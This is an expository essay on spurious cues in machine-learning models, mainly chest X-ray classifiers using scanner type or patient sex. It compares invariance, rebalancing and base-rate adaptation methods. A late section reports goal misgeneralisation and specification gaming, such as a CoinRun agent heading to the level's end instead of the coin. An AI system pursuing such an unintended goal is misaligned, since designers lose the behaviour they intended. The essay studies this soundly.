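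Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on coloured handwritten digits. Models had to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. The best possible model that ignored colour would reach 75% in both.

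Later work was less encouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which the method selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another one. Researchers have continued to extend the method, and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) covers versions for data without recorded environments.

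Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start instead from the individual case. Let X(z) be the image a patient would have produced with scanner *z*. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

so that the same patient would get the same output on either machine. Nobody can observe both images under otherwise identical conditions, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data. These depend on what causes what. If the condition causes the features, as pneumonia causes an opacity, the model's output must be independent of the scanner *among patients with the same diagnosis*. If the features cause the label, and the link between cue and label comes from a common cause, the output must be independent of the cue overall.

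Using the wrong condition can make a model worse. The model that ignores the scanner flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of well patients on both machines, so it satisfies the condition for pneumonia. It also flags 38% of portable-scanner patients and 17% of fixed-scanner patients, because more of the portable-scanner patients are ill. Forcing those two percentages to be equal would make the model discard real signs of disease. In experiments on product reviews, Veitch and colleagues added a penalty for violating each condition. The matching penalty made models more robust when the link between cue and label changed, while the mismatched penalty sometimes made them more sensitive to the cue.

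They also prove that requiring invariance can exclude useful information. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer review, and the extra detail may make it more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that must be invariant to enthusiasm cannot use this detail, even though it would be useful on every website.

*Rebalancing* changes the data so that the cue and the label are independent. Developers can give each case the weight P(y)P(z)/P(y, z), where *y* is the label and *z* is the cue. At the first hospital, each ill fixed-scanner patient would count as 2.5 patients and each ill portable patient as 0.625. The base rate of illness would then be 25% on both machines, and a patient with an opacity would have a 73% chance of being ill on either one.

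Developers can also split the model's internal representation into a part *z*₁ for the disease and a part *z*₂ for the cue. They then minimise

classification loss for disease and cue + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. This is called *disentanglement*. In a related adversarial method, a second classifier tries to predict the cue from a single shared representation, and training rewards the network for making it fail.

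### A comparison on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these approaches on chest X-rays, retinal scans and handwritten digits. For the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. They selected training images so that sex correctly predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time, then tested the models on images where the link was absent or reversed. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the disease. Chance accuracy was 50%.

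| Method | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed | Sex recovered | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

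Distance correlation and mutual information are two choices of D. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement in AUC, but it left much more information about sex in the representation than the best combined method did. Combining the methods added more to AUC on the retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial noise pattern. With the link reversed, AUC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing, and 0.98 for rebalancing with distance correlation.

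These are large gains, but a 95% link is very strong. Müller and Berens defend this choice by citing a COVID-19 data set in which nearly all the positive cases came from a single source. The methods helped less with weaker links, and on the digits they brought no substantial gain until the link exceeded 85%. At the imaginary hospital, only 65% of patients are either ill and on the portable machine or well and on the fixed one.

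### What ignoring a cue costs

Ignoring the cue makes predictions worse where the cue still holds. At the first hospital, it leads to ten more errors and lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.85. On the coloured digits, it reduced accuracy in Arjovsky and colleagues' training environments by almost 17 percentage points. The comparison by Müller and Berens provides little evidence about this loss, because neither medical data set had test images that repeated the 95% link.

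Defenders reply that this loss is limited, whereas the harm from a cue that changes may not be. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

If σ² is 10, the best prediction of Y in training gives X₂ a weight of 10/11. If a new environment fixed X₂ at a million, that prediction would be wrong by about 900,000. Only the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone has a finite worst-case error across all the allowed environments.

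The "limited" loss can still be large. In the example, ignoring X₂ raises the mean squared error in training from 0.91 to 10. The harm can be unlimited only if the feature and the loss can both grow without limit. In the hospital case, the scanner has only two values and no model can make more than 2,000 errors on 2,000 patients, so the reply has to rest on the actual numbers. These are still lopsided, since using the scanner saves ten errors at the first hospital and adds 250 at the second. If those were the only two kinds of hospital, ignoring the scanner would be better on average once more than one in 26 were of the second kind. But a designer who can estimate that proportion can compare average errors directly and doesn't need the minimax argument.

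Ignoring a cue can also be the worse mistake. Grünwald and Halpern consider judging a policy by its *regret*, the difference between its loss and the loss of the best policy for the true distribution. In their example with four past cases, using a cue that turns out to be irrelevant adds about 0.07 to the expected loss, while ignoring a cue that turns out to match the condition perfectly adds 0.5. The population in their example doesn't change between the past cases and the next one, so the example doesn't cover a cue that reverses. But it shows that a preference for ignoring cues depends partly on caring more about the worst loss than about missed opportunities.

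The harm also falls unevenly. At the first hospital, with a 50% cut-off, the only patients harmed are those with an opacity on the fixed scanner who are not ill. They now get false alarms, while ill patients with an opacity on the same scanner benefit.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a cue can reduce accuracy even if the cue adds no information to the other features. In its simplest example, the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it gives no information about how z₂ affects y. Training picks the smallest weights that fit. Without the cue, the model predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With the cue, it predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. This is exactly right if α is 2, so removing the cue then makes predictions worse whenever z₂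 is not zero. Removing it improves those predictions if α is negative.

With more features, removing the same cue can help one group and hurt another. In experiments on celebrity photographs, online comments and digits, Khani and Liang found that removing the cue lowered average accuracy, but its effect on individual groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. They also prove that balancing cue and label does not guarantee that removing the cue will help. Their remedy, robust self-training, also trains the model on unlabelled examples. It kept average accuracy close to that of the model with the cue and made predictions robust to changes in the cue.

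The 2026 comparison offers a partial answer, since the best methods removed most of the information about sex without lowering the AUC on X-rays where the link was absent. But Müller and Berens report results for whole test sets, which can hide losses in particular groups of patients. They also studied one cue that they already knew about, whereas in practice developers have to find the cues first. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to locate the layers of a network where a shortcut appears.

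Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, the model became less robust to the presence or absence of earrings. If a developer removes every trace of the portable scanner, the model may likewise rely more on the patient's position, which carries much of the same information.

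## The view that the cue should stay and its base rate be re-estimated

A model that ignores the scanner still relies on a base rate. At the first imaginary hospital, it gives every patient a 25% starting probability of pneumonia, which treats the condition as equally common on both machines. Ignoring a cue is therefore also a fixed assumption about how the cue and the condition are related, and some researchers think developers should find out the true relation instead. In their view, using the scanner is fine, but it is a mistake to apply the 40% and 10% rates at a hospital where they are false. They would keep the cue and estimate new rates there.

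*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) turns this view into a method called test-time label-shift adaptation. *Label shift* is a population shift in which the base rate changes but the condition looks the same as before. The paper applies the idea to combinations of condition and cue, so the imaginary hospital has four classes: ill or well, each with a portable or a fixed scan. The method assumes that hospitals may differ in the share of patients in each class but not in how the images within a class look.

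### How the adaptation works

The formula is

p_t(y, z | x) ∝ [p_s(y, z | x) / p_s(y, z)] × p_t(y, z),

where x is the image, y the condition and z the cue. The subscript s stands for the source, or training population, and t for the target, or deployment population. The sign ∝ means that the results for the four classes still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Developers first train a model to predict the condition and the cue together, which gives p_s(y, z | x), the probability of each class for a given image. They then count how common each class was in training to get p_s(y, z). At the first hospital, 20% of patients were ill with a portable scan, 30% were well with a portable scan, 5% were ill with a fixed scan and 45% were well with a fixed scan.

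Dividing by these shares removes the old base rates from the prediction. For a fixed-scanner patient with an opacity, the model gives a 47% chance of being ill and a 53% chance of being well. Dividing these by 5% and 45% gives 9.4 and 1.2. Their ratio is 8, the likelihood ratio of an opacity, which should hold at any hospital where the disease looks the same.

The last factor, p_t(y, z), brings in the new hospital's rates. Adding the results for the two scanner types then gives the probability of pneumonia. At the second hospital, which scans everyone on a fixed machine, the same patient's probability rises from 47% to 73%.

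The new rates are hard to estimate because the new hospital's images come without diagnoses. Sun and colleagues use *expectation-maximisation*, which repeats two steps. The first step calculates every new patient's class probabilities from the current guess at the rates, beginning with the training rates. The second averages those probabilities over all the patients to get the next guess. At the second hospital, the estimated share of ill patients would start at 10%, rise to 14.7%, 18.6% and 21.3%, and settle at 25%. This works without diagnoses because a 10% rate would produce only 340 opacities among 2,000 patients, and the hospital has 550.

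Before adapting the model, Sun and colleagues calibrate it on labelled cases from the training population. They also borrow a step from people who want to remove the cue altogether, training the model as though all four classes were equally common and restoring the real training rates afterwards. Without this step, a network might learn an easy cue but not the signs of the disease, and new base rates could not fix that.

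### The chest X-ray experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the cue was the patient's sex. They built 21 test populations of 512 images each by mixing two extreme populations in different proportions. Sex predicted the diagnosis perfectly in both extremes, but in opposite directions. The training data were a 95-to-5 mix of the two.

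The ordinary model's AUC fell steadily as the test mix moved away from the training mix. Models designed to ignore sex had about the same AUC on every mix. The adapted model had the highest AUC except where sex and effusion were independent, where the cue contained no information and the model did no better than those that ignored it. It did well even where the link had reversed, because a reversed cue is just as informative once the model has the right rates.

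All 21 populations came from the same collection, so effusion looked the same in each of them. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when its main assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds across real hospitals.

### Where adaptation lost

The results were more mixed on four standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the model predicts a celebrity's hair colour, with sex as the cue. In Waterbirds, it predicts the type of bird, with the background as the cue. In MultiNLI, it predicts how two sentences are logically related, with negation words as the cue. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, with mentions of minority groups as the cue.

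| Benchmark | Largest class in training | Largest class in test | Average accuracy, ordinary model | Average accuracy, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% | 49% | 95.93% | 95.55% |
| Waterbirds | 73% | 39% | 93.19% | 95.23% |
| MultiNLI | 49% | 49% | 82.70% | 82.60% |
| CivilComments | 55% | 65% | 88.00% | 85.03% |

Adaptation helped on Waterbirds, where the mix of classes changed most, and made little difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CivilComments it did three percentage points worse than the ordinary model. The largest class there was even larger in the test data, and Sun and colleagues explain that this favoured the ordinary model, which had learned features suited to that class.

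The adapted model caught more toxic comments than the ordinary model but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. It recognised 70% of toxic comments that did not mention a minority group and 71% of those that did, compared with 55% and 52% for the ordinary model. Someone who cares most about catching abuse might therefore prefer the adapted model, even though its average accuracy, which the method is designed to maximise, was lower.

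Adaptation can also reduce accuracy on a small class while leaving the average almost unchanged. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the worst-performing class fell from 67% to 57%. Correct base rates improve predictions for the population as a whole, but not necessarily for every group in it.

### Using a cue without recording it

The method requires a record of the cue for the training cases. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm, Stable Feature Boosting, that doesn't need this record. It uses training data from several environments to separate stable features from unstable ones. At a new hospital, a model that uses only the stable features gives each patient a provisional diagnosis, or *pseudo-label*. A second model then learns from the pseudo-labels what the unstable features indicate at that hospital.

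Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so the algorithm has to correct for their errors. Let Ŷ be the pseudo-label, Y the true condition and X_U the unstable feature. If ε₁ is the share of ill patients whom the pseudo-labels get right, and ε₀ the share of well patients, then

P(Y = 1 | X_U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Suppose opacities are the stable feature and the developers know nothing about how the first hospital uses its two machines. The algorithm labels a patient with an opacity as ill with probability 73%, and a patient without one with probability 7%. It then labels 32% of portable patients and 18% of fixed-scanner patients as ill, which understates the difference between the machines. These pseudo-labels are right for 60% of ill patients and 87% of well ones, and the algorithm can estimate both figures from the stable model's probabilities. Correcting for these error rates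 turns 32% into 40% and 18% into 10%, which are the true rates, without using any diagnoses.

The algorithm then combines the two predictions:

odds given both features = (odds given the stable feature × odds given the unstable feature) / odds at the overall base rate.

The division is necessary because both predictions already include the base rate. For a portable patient with an opacity, the odds are (8/3 × 2/3) / (1/3), or 16 to 3, which is the same 84% as under Bayes' rule.

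All this requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Otherwise the pseudo-labels could be more accurate on one machine than on the other, and a single correction would not work for both. Eastwood and colleagues give a counterexample that can be adapted to hospitals. Half of all patients have an opacity and, independently, half have a portable scan. At one hospital, the ill patients are those with an opacity and a portable scan. At another, they are those with an opacity and a fixed scan. Both hospitals have the same mix of unlabelled images, and half of the patients with an opacity are ill at each. Among those patients, a portable scan indicates illness at the first hospital and its absence at the second, but no algorithm could discover this from the unlabelled images.

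Real portable scans may violate this condition. If patients who stay in bed have more severe pneumonia, their opacities may be easier to see.

The method's large gains came from artificial data. In a simulation that met the condition, the stable features alone gave 75% accuracy, and adding the adapted unstable feature raised this to 89%. Accuracy was also 89% in a simulation that violated the condition, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a weaker condition may be enough. On coloured digits, accuracy rose from 71% to 88%. The gains were only two or three percentage points on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On Camelyon17, a medical data set, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

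Like invariant risk minimisation, Stable Feature Boosting has trouble when the overall base rate changes. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*. They divide the base rate out of the stable prediction, as Sun and colleagues do, and also use the unstable features to work out which training environment a new case most resembles. Their method scored 83.4% on PACS, compared with 81.2% for Stable Feature Boosting. On two other image benchmarks, their method beat the best competitor by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. They acknowledge that the assumptions needed to separate the two kinds of features are hard to check in practice.

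*Multi-label* images, which can show several objects, raise a similar problem. While the model is in use, *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) re-estimates how often one object appears alongside another, without changing the underlying network.

### How the new rates can be wrong

The most serious danger is that the disease looks different at the new site. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this conditional shift and gives the example of tumours whose appearance varies between scanners. Suppose the second hospital's machine produced opacities in 20% of well patients instead of 10%. Expectation-maximisation would count the extra opacities as illness and estimate that 36% of patients were ill, when only 25% were. It would then estimate an 82% chance of pneumonia for a patient with an opacity, when the correct figure would be 57%. The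 old rates would have given 47%, which is closer.

The new site may also assign diagnoses by different rules. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) studied a case in which the new site's labelling standard could not represent one of the classes. The rate-estimation and detection procedures it tested did not reveal this, so someone had to learn it from the site's documentation.

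Small samples add random error. In the running example, an estimate from 64 patients would typically miss the true 25% by about eight percentage points, and one from 512 patients by about three. On coloured digits, Sun and colleagues came closer to the results they got with the true rates when they adapted with 512 images than with 64. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested other adaptation methods on data with unstable cues and few unlabelled target cases. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. According to the paper, unstable cues can produce wrong pseudo-labels, and these errors then spread during training.

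Poor calibration harms the estimates too. When Sun and colleagues skipped the calibration step on the chest X-rays, AUC fell for every method and varied more between runs. A large gap also opened between adaptation with estimated rates and adaptation with the true rates, which suggests calibration matters mainly for estimating the rates.

Better estimators may reduce some of these errors. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes one that consistently beat expectation-maximisation on two standard image collections. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for the robustness of maximum-likelihood estimates, the kind expectation-maximisation produces. Both still assume label shift, so neither handles a disease that looks different at the new site.

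Developers can adjust only for cues they know about, and their records of those cues are often incomplete. Sun and colleagues tried filling in missing cue labels with a model's predictions. With about 94% of the training labels missing, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on three of the benchmarks. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 85% to 80% and worst-class accuracy from 79% to 67%, although the researchers conclude that accuracy barely drops.

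A cue that nobody recorded needs a different approach. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, prove that when a hidden subgroup affects all the observed data and becomes more or less common in the new population, developers can still find the best predictor if the training data include suitable proxies, or indirect measurements, of the subgroup. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, show how to adapt without reconstructing the hidden variable. With these methods, developers need to record good proxies for the cue instead of the cue itself.

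### The dispute over models that encode patient traits

To adjust for a cue, a model must be able to recognise it. Some researchers regard that ability as a risk when the cue is a patient's sex or race. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined a large pretrained model that turns chest X-rays into numerical features for other models to use. The distributions of these features differed significantly in ten of 12 pairwise comparisons between groups defined by sex or race, compared with four of 12 for an ordinary network.

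Models built on these features also performed unevenly. In detecting effusion, they scored about 11% below average for Black patients on a measure that combines true and false positive rates. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model may be unsafe for clinical use.

Sun and colleagues used features from the same pretrained model in their X-ray experiment and confirmed that the features could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.86 for effusion. But they argue that this information makes it possible to adjust predictions to a population with a different make-up, in ways that can benefit every group. They add that it needs careful handling, and that there can be valid reasons not to use it at all.

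The reply answers part of the objection. In Glocker and colleagues' training data, 33% of Black patients' X-rays and 41% of White patients' showed effusion. They tested the models on samples with equal disease rates, so a model that carried over the old rates would have missed effusion more often in Black patients. New base rates would correct that error. But the AUC gap between the groups was also larger than with the ordinary network. As with the two scanners, base rates don't affect how well a model ranks patients within a group, so old base rates can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues' X-ray results don't show that every group benefits either, because they include only one AUC for each population.

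Later evidence partly supports both sides. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on one chest X-ray collection. Models that encoded more about patients' traits tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, and those that encoded less were often the fairest at new sites. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may encode a trait without using it. They also did not test a method that re-estimates base rates at the new site, so their results do not show how one would compare.

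Glocker co-wrote *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), whose results are less favourable to removing traits. The paper proves that if the training and test populations are the same, removing information about a trait either changes nothing or discards something useful for diagnosis. In experiments where the training and test populations differed, removal helped only when the disease had looked different in one group during training and the trait was easy to recognise. It brought little benefit when the groups had differed in base rates, which is the situation Sun and colleagues want to correct.

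### Use in hospitals

Hospital studies mostly use simpler corrections than these. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) says that medical models are still commonly developed with too little attention to changes in prevalence. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 74% of the development cases were benign, compared with 52% of the test cases. Ordinary calibration on the development cases could not correct for this difference, but adjusting for the changed base rate reduced the calibration error.

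Using the right base rate doesn't always improve predictions. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* adjusted predictions using the actual share of dengue cases in each test set. This improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairs of training and test sets. Errors in estimating the rate can't explain the other eight, because the study used the true rate.

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested, on data from another hospital, a model that reads heart tracings. A correction that needed no local diagnoses cut the average gap between predicted and observed disease rates from 0.251 to 0.014. This correction used the prevalence in the model's training data and did not estimate the new hospital's rates. Recalibration with local diagnoses worked better where the two hospitals' rates differed most.

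*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two breast-screening services where a model's cut-off was adjusted while it was running. The model initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the cut-offs using the data collected so far, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Adjusting the cut-off doesn't require knowing how many women have cancer, but it doesn't correct the model's probabilities. The mix of women also varied considerably from week to week, which makes it hard to tell a lasting change from chance.

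A hospital can estimate new base rates quickly from unlabelled images, but it needs diagnoses to check them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that testing for a change in base rates requires true labels from both before and after the change. Such labels are often scarce, though this test needs fewer of them than a test for a change in how findings relate to disease. A hospital that adapts its model would therefore need to confirm the diagnosis in a sample of its own patients.

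## The view that it depends on what the system was asked to do

The three views so far judge a model by how well it predicts who is ill. Other researchers think you can't tell from predictive accuracy alone whether a model has gone wrong, because it may use the scanner correctly and still do a job nobody gave it. Two hospitals could run the same model on identical patients, and it might be misaligned at only one because they wanted different things from it.

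### Three tasks for one X-ray

A hospital might want an image model to report the probability that a patient has pneumonia. It might instead want the strength of the evidence from the lungs in the image, which a doctor would combine with everything else known about the patient. Or it might only want to know whether an opacity is visible. For a patient with a clear opacity, the right answers in the running example are:

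| Task | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pneumonia | 84% | 47% |
| Strength of the evidence (likelihood ratio) | 8 | 8 |
| Is an opacity visible? | Yes | Yes |

If the task is to give the probability, the scanner belongs in the answer. A model that ignored it would give both patients 73%.

If the task is to report how strong the image evidence is, using the scanner type is an error. Suppose a doctor wants to know how much the image should change the odds of disease, and divides the model's posterior odds by the hospital-wide odds of 1 to 3. The answer should be 8 for both patients, but it is 16 for the portable-scanner patient and 2.7 for the fixed-scanner patient, because the model's odds also include a factor of 2 for the portable scanner or 1/3 for the fixed one. A doctor who knows which scanner was used may then count that information twice.

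Kina and Petersen propose a correction that suits this task, although they present it as a general remedy for shortcuts. It converts the predictions for each group of patients to a common base rate. If *r* is the model's probability, π_g the base rate in the patient's group and π\* the common rate, the corrected probability is

(π\*/π_g) r / [(π\*/π_g) r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r)].

With a common rate of 25%, the 84% and the 47% both become 73%. Any other common rate would also give the two patients the same number.

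If the task is to say whether an opacity is visible, the scanner is irrelevant as long as the image is clear. When the image is unclear, people can reasonably disagree about whether the scanner matters. Suppose an image shows a faint smudge that appears three times as often in patients with a real opacity as in patients without one. Opacities occur in 38% of portable patients and 17% of fixed-scanner patients, so the smudge has a 65% chance of being a real opacity on the portable machine and a 38% chance on the fixed one. A model that reports whichever answer is more likely will report an opacity for the portable patient but not for the fixed-scanner patient, even if the smudges look identical. Whether that is right depends on whether the designers want to know what is in the lung or want a description of the picture.

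### Where the failure lies

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of objective, which helps to locate a failure. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind. The *design objective* is what they use to build the system, such as a scoring rule. The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the finished system does.

Suppose the designers at the first imaginary hospital wanted the model to read the lungs, but they trained it to predict pneumonia labels, and using the scanner as a cue lowered its loss. The model did what the design objective rewarded, but that objective did not match the ideal one. This is a specification failure. Collecting data from more patients at the same hospital would not help, because using the scanner would lower the loss on that data too.

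If the designers wanted the probability of pneumonia for patients at that hospital, nothing has failed, as long as the 40% and 10% rates are still right. If they also wanted probabilities for the second hospital, the training data misrepresented the patients they had in mind, which is again a specification failure.

Goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design objective and the revealed one. The design objective is correct on the training cases, but another aim fits those cases as well as the intended one does, and the model learns that other aim.

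### The coin at the end of the level

A clear example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour so that it earns more reward. The agent earned reward only for reaching the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the end scored just as well as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels without the intended aim.

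An agent like this still picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), one such agent reached the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the first agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

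The remedy was easy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In Shah and colleagues' work, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough.

At the first hospital, 35% of the patients break the pattern, either ill on the fixed machine or well on the portable one, but training still favours using the scanner type as a cue. An opacity is an imperfect sign of pneumonia, so knowing the scanner type lowers the loss as long as it adds information. The coin, however, fully determines the reward, so an agent that can recognise it gains little from knowing where coins usually are. Adding training cases that break the pattern can fix goal misgeneralisation, but in the hospital the designers would have to change the patient mix until the scanner type was uninformative, or change the objective.

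Changing the training objective may also help in games like CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training that is only approximately successful can produce goal misgeneralisation if it maximises average reward, but not if it minimises worst-case regret. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

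### Different uses of the same terms

Shah and colleagues classify Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learned the aim "detect hospital". But if the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, relying on it improved the training score, so by the reasoning above this was a specification failure. The disagreement is about what belongs to the specification. Shah and colleagues ask whether the feedback on the training cases was correct, and every patient's label can be correct even when the mix of patients rewards a model for recognising the hospital.

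*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies the cases differently. It uses "specification gaming" for flawed specifications, including training data that give the system incentives its designers did not want, so the scanner would count as specification gaming. It links goal misgeneralisation to underspecification, where several goals fit the training data equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), however, says that *mis*specification is often due to under-specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralisation more loosely, as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, which could cover either the coin or the scanner.

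Authors also disagree about which systems can have the problem. Langosco and colleagues restrict the term to reinforcement learning, because they think a system's goals and capabilities are hard to separate when it only learns to predict labels. Shah and colleagues apply it to any learning system whose behaviour fits some unintended goal and that could do the intended task after a little tuning. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

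*Outer vs inner misalignment* gives two tests that classify the scanner failure differently. The first applies the original scoring rule to the system's behaviour in the new setting. Bad behaviour counts as misspecification if it scores well and misgeneralisation if it scores badly. The model that uses the scanner misses every case at the second hospital, so it scores badly and the failure is misgeneralisation. The second test classifies the failure by its main cause, either incorrect training rewards or the system's own tendency to generalise in a certain way. The training data did reward using the scanner, which suggests misspecification. The essay favours the second test when the new setting is very different, because the original scoring rule may then have several reasonable extensions.

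Whether to call reliance on a shortcut misalignment matters less than how to fix it. To choose a fix, a developer needs to know whether the training cases failed to distinguish between two aims or favoured the wrong one.

### Equally accurate models that use different cues

Retraining the model a few times can help answer that question. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training population. The model it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as its random initial weights.

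In a simple epidemic model, for example, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. Many pairs of values therefore fit the counts equally well but can give predictions for the epidemic's peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

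D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical imaging. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two models had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

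This experiment doesn't reveal which features the models were using, but a test on language models does more to identify them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, then checked whether the models associated professions with men or women. The models' scores on the standard test were all between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on gender much more than others, a difference that did not show up in their standard test scores.

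D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with *structural* failures, in which the best possible score on the training population requires the unwanted cue. A structural failure should appear every time the developer retrains the model, whereas a failure caused by underspecification will vary. If the designers wanted a reading of the lungs, relying on the scanner is a structural failure, since every model that ignores the scanner has a higher loss. Fixing it would add ten errors at the first hospital, whereas choosing a better model from an underspecified set need not reduce accuracy on the training population.

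When several aims score equally well, something other than the score determines which one a system learns. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. By contrast, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually influenced choices more than colour did among 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. An aim from an early stage of training could also persist after the agent had learned a new one. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history, but a designer who looked only at the reward would not have known which feature to expect.

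### The chest drain

A model can also rely on a cue that is accurate and probably stable, and still be of little use. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. Drains therefore predict pneumothorax, and should do so at any hospital that treats it this way.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases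 without.

A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated. A detector that found every chest drain and nothing else would catch 80% of the cases in this test set, but doctors had already treated all of those patients. Zech and colleagues similarly say that models that rely on such cues may generalise but have little clinical use.

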